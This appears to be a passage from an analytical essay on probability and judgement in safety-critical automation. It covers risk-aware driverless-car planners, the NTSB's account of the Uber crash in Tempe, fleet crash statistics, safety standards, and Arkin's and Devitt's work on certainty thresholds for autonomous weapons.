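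An estimate that can only be too high works well for checking a path against R_max, because any error makes the car more likely to stay behind the cyclist. It is less suitable for deciding between two people, because overstating the risk to one can lead the car to endanger the other. In the two-path example with equal weights, overstating the occupant's probability on path B by a little more than two thirds would send the car down path A, closer to the pedestrian.

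The paper on perspectives raises the separate question of whose uncertainty the car should use. The Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's predictions, but a driver with the car in their blind spot can predict its movements with far less certainty than the car can predict theirs. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that severity also differs between the two parties in a collision, and that the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. They are right about uncertainty, but the planner does account for differences in severity. Its formulas give the lighter road user a larger change in velocity and treat unprotected people separately.

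The planner can minimise risk from the car's perspective, other road users' perspectives or both. It was tested in 683 scenarios at junctions, merging lanes and a highway. Using both perspectives rather than only the car's raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one merging scenario, the car moved into a narrow gap when the planner assumed that other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when it assumed that they could not.

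The researchers chose these assumptions by hand, as low, moderate or high uncertainty, because models of what other drivers expect a car to do are still at an early stage. The probabilities based on them are thus judgements about other people's judgements. It is also unclear what these probabilities measure. A surprised driver may react badly, which is a good reason for a car to avoid surprising people, but the other road users in these simulations never reacted to the car. The reductions of 8.4% to 22.3% are in risk as other people are assumed to estimate it, not in crashes or injuries.

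## Driverless cars on public roads: a fatal crash and the crash record of fleets

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in simulation, where a wrong probability could not injure anyone. On public roads, investigators can reconstruct a crash from the car's data and find the assumption that failed, and statisticians can count crashes across a fleet. Neither method produces the probability a car needs at a given moment, so engineers have developed other ways to estimate it.

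### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with one operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

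| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | The car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between next lane and stationary | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
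| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | can no longer steer around it; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

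The sensors tracked Herzberg without failing from 5.6 seconds before impact. The problems began with the software's prediction of her path. The software combined an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the object was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

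With 2.6 seconds left, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact. It could have stopped in about 42 m, even within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. But the software classified the object as a stationary bicycle outside the car's path, and a tenth of a second later as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within those limits.

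### Design assumptions as judged probabilities

Several assumptions in Uber's design had the same effect as judged probabilities close to 0 or 1, although the NTSB does not describe the design in terms of probability. For example, a planner that treats every unknown object as stationary and expects every bicycle to travel along its lane gives no weight to the chance that an unknown object will move into the road or that someone will push a bicycle across it.

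The software also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the probability of crossing was not quite zero, because the software could still predict a crossing from a person's observed movement. That required it to classify the person continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Under Bayes' theorem, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because the theorem multiplies by the starting value. Evidence could have raised even a small starting probability. If Uber's software had given a 10% probability to "a person crossing the road", and half of such crossings ended in a collision when the car carried on, the probability of a collision would have been 0.05, ten times the braking threshold of 0.005 in the earlier example. ACAS X weights its actions by the probabilities of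 several possible states in this way, whereas Uber's planner relied on the class assigned to the object at that moment.

The delay before braking also depended on unstated probabilities. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms would otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. If a collision was unavoidable after that second, the software did not brake hard to reduce the speed of impact.

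Whether such a delay is sensible depends on how often alarms are real and how often operators respond in time. Suppose that one alarm in ten is real, that an unnecessary hard stop does 1 unit of harm and a collision 200, and that immediate braking would prevent the collision. Braking at once causes an expected 0.9 units of harm per alarm, from unnecessary stops. Waiting causes 0.1 × 200 × m, or 20m, where m is the probability that the operator fails to act in time. Waiting is better only if m is below 0.045, so operators would have to respond in time to more than 95% of real emergencies. On the night of the crash, the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving.

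Uber had evidence against some of these assumptions. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, which Uber had trained them to expect. However, Uber would not have found the problem in its crash record. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car, and the test car had not hit a pedestrian in any of the 37.

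### The Board's findings

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down from 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

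This account covers the software's assumptions mainly under the inadequate risk assessment. That is reasonable for a test car, since developers expect unfinished software to make mistakes and employ an operator to catch them. But Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a British closed-course test the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

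Uber later changed the assumptions. The new software could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and braked to reduce the severity of a crash it could not avoid. Uber also phased out the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, as Fortune also reports. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because engineers who know exactly how a crash happened can easily write software that avoids it.

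### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Human drivers cause few deaths per mile, so a company would find it difficult to avoid arguing about individual assumptions just by showing that its cars rarely kill anyone.

Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of r at which a record this clean would have a probability of only 5%:

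e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 million miles without a fatal crash, for example, the upper bound is 3 per 100 million miles. Someone who starts by treating all rates as equally likely, and then updates by Bayes' theorem, gets the same bound and can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being lower. Strictly, the bound doesn't justify that statement without a starting assumption about the rates.

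In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their work, gives the human benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

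A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would probably fail this test, since it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles in total. The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. Miles driven by an older version are evidence about the current one only if someone judges the two to be similar enough.

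### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has the largest public record. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel by the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes on those miles with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
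|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals apply its stated method for rates, an exact Poisson interval, to those counts.)

The reduction is 95% for serious injuries and 82% for each of the other two outcomes. The 95% figure is based on only three serious crashes, but even the upper end of the interval is far below the human rate. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% below the expected number (7 instead of 93), and those involving cyclists were 86% below. Rear-end crashes had the smallest reduction among the main types, at 48%. They made up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, a count that includes crashes regardless of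 who was at fault.

The choice of human benchmark affects these percentages. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets, including drunk and tired drivers. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

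A stricter comparison would be with sober, attentive drivers, but Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Another possible comparison is with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used records from San Francisco and found that Uber's human drivers crashed about as often per mile as automated test cars with safety drivers. Both rates were lower than two other estimates of how often people crash. A fleet's safety record can therefore look much better or worse depending on which drivers it is compared with.

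Critics have also questioned the source of the evidence. Gizmodo points out that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research on the company's website, though Waymo replies that the papers were peer reviewed and the raw data are available. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body separate from Waymo, has since published its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

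The independent result for injuries is very close to Waymo's, but the results by city vary more. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had little data. Its researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. These frequencies depend on someone's judgement of what to count, as did the Leeds records of which abdomens were tender.

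Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for automated and human-driven cars, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that files federal crash reports. However, a company's cars could have an ordinary mix of crash types and still crash far too often.

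The record is weakest on deaths. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman criticised Waymo for suggesting that it was already saving lives. Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week at the time, and he estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. The fleet has since grown so much that this estimate no longer applies, but Waymo still accepts that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

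Its 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but the rule of three applies only to a fleet without fatal crashes. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after being hit by a car and then hitting a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so leaving this one out because another driver started it would make the comparison with human drivers unfair.

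### Why a fleet rate cannot guide one manoeuvre

Even an exactly known fleet crash rate would not help a car decide whether to brake. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is an average over all its driving, most of which is uneventful. If a car averages 15 mph and makes ten decisions a second, it makes 2,400 decisions per mile, and the average probability of an injury crash per decision is about 0.0000000003. A car that used this number for every decision would never brake, because even the threshold of 0.005 is millions of times higher.

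A fleet's overall crash record is the wrong reference class for an unusual situation. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on November 6. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

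Both statements can be true. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that seven cars had already entered closed freeway lanes on May 18, which brings the total to at least ten incursions. If none led to a collision, the probability of a collision per incursion could still be as high as 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three. Waymo's published comparison cannot narrow that range because it covers only surface streets.

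After the May incidents, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the recall filing, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failing to recognise the zone would mean the cars had the wrong probability that it was there, whereas they could have put too much weight on other hazards even with the right probability. These faults need different repairs, but the crash rate does not distinguish between them.

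### Rating hazards under ISO 26262

Engineers cannot wait to measure frequencies in every kind of situation, so they use judgement to sort hazards into broad classes. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, requires them to rate the severity, exposure and controllability of each hazardous event that a malfunction could cause. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. In the standard's guidance, E2 means less than 1% of driving time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E4 means more than 10%. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could do so, and at C3, fewer than 90%.

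These judged ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which sets how strict the development process must be. If no rating is zero, a sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. For level D, the standard also sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours, a rate that engineers can estimate from component data.

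Suppose a fault could stop a test car from braking for someone crossing away from a crosswalk, a hazard with severity S3. If engineers think that such crossings occupy less than 1% of driving time and that almost any operator would intervene, they choose E2 and C1. The class numbers add up to 6, so the hazard needs no special safety level. If they put the crossings at just over 1% and expect many operators to be looking elsewhere, they choose E3 and C3, and the sum of 9 requires level C. Engineers often agree on the classes because they are broad, but an error near a boundary can still change the outcome.

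In a car with no driver, engineers can't assume that someone inside will take control, so controllability will often be C3. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, but in the Tempe crash Uber's sensors and software worked as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. It requires engineers to search for situations that trigger such weaknesses, including ones nobody has thought of yet. How long they should search is again partly a matter of judgement.

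### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed using fixed assumptions about other people's behaviour instead of probabilities. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua argued that society would want driverless cars to cause no more than one death per billion hours. They estimated that testing for this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and noted that a software change could require starting again. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require three times that distance.

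The proposed alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines what a careful driver must do. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must give way to a driver who does not yield, even when it has priority, and take care where its view is limited. It must also avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another.

The model turns these duties into formulas. The minimum distance to a car in front is

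d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it will then apply at least, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The required distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. If both cars stay within these limits, the rear car cannot hit the front one, so nobody has to estimate how likely the front car is to brake.

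But someone still has to choose the limits. Setting B at 8 m/s² in effect gives harder braking a probability of zero. According to the NTSB, police in Tempe calculated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. If the front car braked that hard, a car following 40 m behind would hit it, because it would need a gap of about 43 m. A designer could set B at 10 m/s² to be safer, but large margins on every assumption make a car slow and leave gaps that other drivers will cut into. The designer is then weighing how often cars brake hard against the delay from larger margins, which is the calculation that RSS was supposed to avoid.

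RSS has an advantage over Uber's design because its assumptions are explicit. A regulator can ask why B is 8 and check the answer against recorded braking. The Tempe software's assumption that unknown objects stand still mattered just as much, but it was part of the path-prediction code. A later standard, IEEE 2846, lists the kinds of assumptions such safety models should make about other road users but leaves the values to developers.

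The model is less helpful when the car misperceives the scene, since the formulas need positions and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, using probabilities. In Tempe, the software discarded the object's history at each reclassification, so it often had no usable speed for such a formula. RSS is also mainly meant to keep the car from causing a crash, rather than to minimise expected harm. A car that brakes unexpectedly may follow every rule and still be hit from behind.

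### What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators do not generally require a company to prove a low death rate before it puts driverless cars on the road. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal standard limits the crash rate of the driving software. The government has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety considers this system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

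States can demand more. When the NTSB reported on Tempe in 2019, Arizona required companies testing cars without an operator to submit a statement that they met certain conditions, but had no process for checking its accuracy. California requires permits for testing and deployment, and Freedom Bunker reports that rules adopted in April 2026 allow the state's DMV to restrict particular operations instead of a whole fleet. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that it has taken effective action to correct the specific faults, and more safe miles on surface streets would not meet that condition.

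Companies usually support their own decision to deploy with a safety case, a structured argument that the system's remaining risks are acceptable, backed by tests, simulations and analysis. Waymo makes this decision before it releases new software, then uses crash statistics to check whether its decision process works. A safety case can cover situations that have never produced a crash, but its conclusion depends on whether the company thought of the right situations.

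European rules use a careful human driver as a reference point. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and its guidance describes a competent driver's reaction time and braking for comparison. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also refers to careful and competent human drivers. Such a standard lets an examiner test a manoeuvre without knowing how often it will be needed, although someone has to judge what is foreseeable.

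The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closest to setting a numerical target. It gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for putting a system on the market, but allows manufacturers to use other measures. Showing this from driving data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three, or 600 million miles at 20 mph. The regulation therefore relies on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, an assessment of the design, simulations, and track and road tests, followed by reports from vehicles in service.

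## Weapons rules that require a degree of certainty about the target

Regulators can approve a driverless car on evidence about its whole design, but the law of war applies to each attack separately. Under the duty of distinction in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, armed forces may attack only military objects, combatants and civilians who are taking part in the fighting. They must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both duties depend on probabilities, but the Protocol sets no numerical threshold for either.

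To turn these duties into software, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor" between 2007 and 2009. The program would check that an attack complied with the laws of war before an autonomous weapon could fire.

### The order of checks in the ethical governor

Arkin named his governor after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that decides what the robot should do and the controls that carry out the decision. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor checks five conditions and blocks the shot if any fails.

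1. People have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need for the attack.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No prohibition applies. Some prohibitions come from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. Others come from the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when and where to use force in a particular mission.
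4. At least one order requires the attack, for example an order to engage enemy convoys.
5. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps civilian harm to an acceptable level.

For the second condition, the robot's perception software assigns each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and attaches a measure of certainty, λ. The governor compares λ with a threshold, τ, which people set for each class before the mission. If λ is too low, the robot cannot fire, but it can try to get a better view. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes holding fire as the default, which only a human operator can override, and notes that another military could build a robot with the opposite default.

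To check the fifth condition, the governor starts with the most effective weapon against the target and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy it. It discards any that would break a prohibition, then picks the one with the least "carnage", an estimate of casualties and damage to buildings. A table limits civilian harm according to the level of military necessity: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the harm exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is left, the robot does not fire.

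### Where the governor's numbers came from

The designers used made-up placeholders for almost every number in the prototype, including the table of acceptable harm and weapon statistics such as a 20% chance that a Hellfire missile would stop a small convoy and a 90% chance for a 500 lb bomb. In a real weapon, testing could supply the statistics, but the table expresses how many civilian lives a military target is worth, which no test can measure.

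Setting the threshold τ requires a similar judgement. If the only harms are killing a civilian by mistake and letting a combatant go, a threshold of 0.9 minimises expected harm only if the first is nine times as bad as the second.

The governor's rule uses the probability λ, but the design did not include a way of producing it. Arkin assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty. He left open how the governor would combine λ with other intelligence about the target, although he expected the method to be probabilistic.

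The prototype also discarded some of the information in λ by turning the evidence into yes-or-no statements, such as "target is discriminated", before it applied the rules. A target that only just passed the threshold therefore counted the same as a certain one. If a convoy contains ten people, each with a 0.9 probability of being a combatant, the expected number of civilians among them is one, but an estimate of carnage that treats all ten as combatants counts no civilians.

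### How far Arkin built and tested it

In the conclusion of his 2007 report, Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). By the time of his final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the team had a working prototype that controlled an unmanned aircraft in MissionLab, the laboratory's own simulator.

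In one demonstration, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500 lb bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, which the table allowed at that level of necessity.

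These demonstrations are evidence that the software applies its rules correctly to the facts it receives. They do not show how often real sensors would supply wrong facts, because the simulated aircraft had already identified its targets. The science writer Paul Hyman found it impossible to tell whether the US Defense Department would ever use the system. In a 2017 chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Arkin still thought that such ethical software was probably a decade or two from the battlefield. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes his later work on a way to rate a weapon's legal and ethical readiness.

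### What it means when a classifier flags someone

The obvious source for λ is a classifier, a program that sorts people into combatants and civilians from sensor data. Suppose that in tests a classifier detects 95% of combatants and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. The probability that a flagged person is a combatant also depends on what proportion of the people scanned are combatants, so it need not be 95%.

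If a town has 10,000 people and 1% are combatants, the classifier flags 95 of the 100 combatants and 495 of the 9,900 civilians. Only 95 of the 590 flagged people are combatants, or about 16%. In Bayes' theorem, with the 1% as the starting probability, this is

P(combatant | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16

The starting probability is called the base rate, and the result changes greatly with it.

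| Share of people present who are combatants | Probability that a flagged person is a combatant |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% |

Testers can measure how often the system flags combatants (95%) and civilians (5%), but someone has to judge the base rate, the share of combatants among the people at a particular place and hour. If that judgement is wrong, people who are probably civilians can easily pass a strict threshold. Suppose planners who have watched a road at night judge that 40% of the people on it are combatants. The weapon then gives a flagged person a 93% probability of being a combatant, which passes a threshold of 0.9. If it arrives on market day, when the true share is 2%, it still calculates 93%, although the probability based on the true share is only 28%.

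The classifier may have a built-in base rate that nobody chose. If its developers trained it on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, its outputs will tend to reflect a base rate of 50%. It could then output a λ of 0.95 for a flagged person in the town, where the correct figure is 0.16. This λ was well calibrated for the training data, but in the town the governor would let the robot fire at flagged people, most of whom would be civilians.

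A flagged person in the town would have a 90% probability of being a combatant only if the classifier were much better, wrongly flagging no more than about 1 civilian in 940. By the rule of three, showing this error rate would take about 2,800 error-free tests on civilians who resemble those in the town.

Adding a second sensor can also raise the probability. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, two flags raise the probability from 16% to 78%. But if both sensors mistake a shovel for a rifle, the second flag doesn't raise it any further.

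### Devitt's case for asking what a weapon knows

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that designers should draw on epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. She aims to describe what a weapon would have to know before its actions could be justified, so that states have something systematic to check in their legal reviews of new weapons. She does not argue for or against such weapons.

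She begins with the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A soldier may conclude that someone is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. Even if the conclusion is correct, the soldier isn't justified in believing it, because the organisation treats fighters too.

A justified, true belief may still not be enough. In another of Devitt's cases, a soldier in a tank is about to fire at a building when a surveillance feed shows civilians in front of it. The enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there. The feed's good record justifies the soldier's belief, but the belief is true only by luck. This matters for weapons because an enemy will try to deceive them, and a sensor's past accuracy is weak evidence once someone has started to tamper with it.

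Devitt recommends Bayesian reasoning because it allows degrees of belief, updates them as evidence arrives and connects them to decisions. She combines it with the philosopher Ernest Sosa's account of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge if it is accurate because of the skill that produced it. An archer who hits the target because of a gust of wind has not hit it through skill. Sosa also describes a higher level, reflective knowledge, which requires understanding how one came to hold the belief.

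Devitt compares three designs. The first acts only on knowledge, within narrow limits. An example is the Phalanx gun, which protects ships and fires only at objects whose speed and course fit an incoming missile. The second acts on credences, like an autonomous supply vehicle that predicts where other objects will move and picks a route. The third, which she favours, does both. A drone of this kind would navigate and classify what it sees using credences, but would need reflective knowledge, and appropriate human input and control, before it used lethal force.

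It is hard to see how an engineer could program the condition "fire only if you know". A belief has to be true to count as knowledge, and a machine can check this only by gathering more evidence, which gives it another probability. In practice, Devitt's proposal would probably become a high probability threshold and a set of checks on how the machine arrived at its probability. These checks might cover which sensors contributed, whether they still work and whether the surroundings resemble those in the tests.

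The added checks are the valuable part, because a weapon could meet a probability threshold without examining its target. If planners judge that 99% of the people in an area are combatants, a weapon with a threshold of 0.95 could fire at anyone there. A requirement for reflective knowledge would prevent this, since the weapon would have no evidence about the particular person. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally relies on its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses contact with the last two, the camera alone might not be enough, and the drone might have to withdraw.

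Devitt suggests that a future weapon could achieve reflective knowledge with layered Bayesian models, in which higher layers contain general principles that limit how lower ones interpret the evidence. But the top layer would also need starting probabilities, which would themselves be judgements. She also leaves open how competent a weapon must be before anyone should release it.

Even a correct identification may not settle what to do. Devitt retells a story from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan saw a young girl circling them and reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. A machine might have correctly classified her as a lawful target, but the soldiers did not shoot her.

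### Whether a tested error rate can satisfy the duty of distinction

Devitt argues that people can trust a system whose individual decisions they cannot explain, provided that testing has shown it to be reliable. Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that testing will show this. An attack is indiscriminate, and therefore illegal, if it uses a weapon that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target. The critics argue that soldiers cannot direct a weapon this way if it often confuses civilians with combatants.

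The essay *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single degree of reliability. A rifle that works in a forest may jam in a desert, though less often for a marine who keeps sand out of it than for a novice. Some missiles destroy enemy radar by homing in on the strongest radio signal. They work predictably, but near a civilian transmitter they will predictably hit the wrong thing, and the essay blames the people who chose to use them there. On this view, a tested error rate can't prove that a weapon is lawful everywhere or unlawful everywhere.

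A commander can often reduce mistakes more by limiting where and when a weapon operates than an engineer can by improving it. In the base-rate example, the same classifier is nearly useless for choosing targets in a town where 1% of people are combatants and much more informative where half are. The essay suggests that it may be acceptable to send a fully autonomous weapon into an enemy trench system for a short time, because armies already shell trenches without judging each shell separately.

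But a trench can also contain wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects. A classifier that recognises uniforms and rifles would flag most of them, and its 5% error rate for civilians doesn't measure how often it does so. Arkin's governor had a rule for soldiers who surrender, but it depended on the robot detecting the surrender.

If reliability depends on the setting, as the essay argues, testing also becomes much harder, because testers need results for each kind of setting. Five types of terrain, four types of weather, and day and night make 40 combinations. At 2,800 tests each, that is 112,000 tests on civilians, without accounting for how an enemy might adapt. Commanders will have to judge how far results from one setting apply to another.

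Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers' estimates are judgements too, and often poor ones. In his chapter for UNODA, Arkin describes how people under stress fit new information to what they already expect, and says this may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that robots could combine more information faster and would not be angry or afraid. They also would not need to protect themselves, so they could hold fire when a soldier might feel forced to shoot.

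The last point is Arkin's best, because it applies even to a robot that is no better than a soldier at recognising combatants. If waiting is less dangerous, the threshold of certainty for firing can be higher. The advantage disappears if the robot is protecting soldiers nearby, since waiting then endangers them. The rest of the argument is a prediction about technology, and people's mistakes are not evidence that a particular machine makes fewer. The reliability essay rightly proposes instead comparing soldiers who use autonomous weapons with soldiers who use ordinary ones in the same conditions.

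People might not accept a weapon that only matches a soldier's error rate. Devitt expects them to demand far greater competence from a weapon than from a soldier, because one fault could be repeated in thousands of copies. In Arkin's survey for his Army project, 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. People with military experience and policymakers were more likely than others to favour the same standards for both. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties, so the survey is a poor guide to what the people most at risk would accept.

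### Error rates in recent targeting

The best-known public figures on AI-supported targeting come from press reports and officials' remarks, not from independent tests. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the algorithms of Maven, the US military's main targeting program, did so about 60% of the time. In snow, their rate fell to around 30%.

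In a more worrying case, reported by Defense One in 2021, a US Air Force general described an experimental program that recognised missiles well from one angle. On images from another angle, it was right only about 25% of the time, but its confidence was still about 90%. A governor with a threshold of 0.9 could have accepted many of these identifications.

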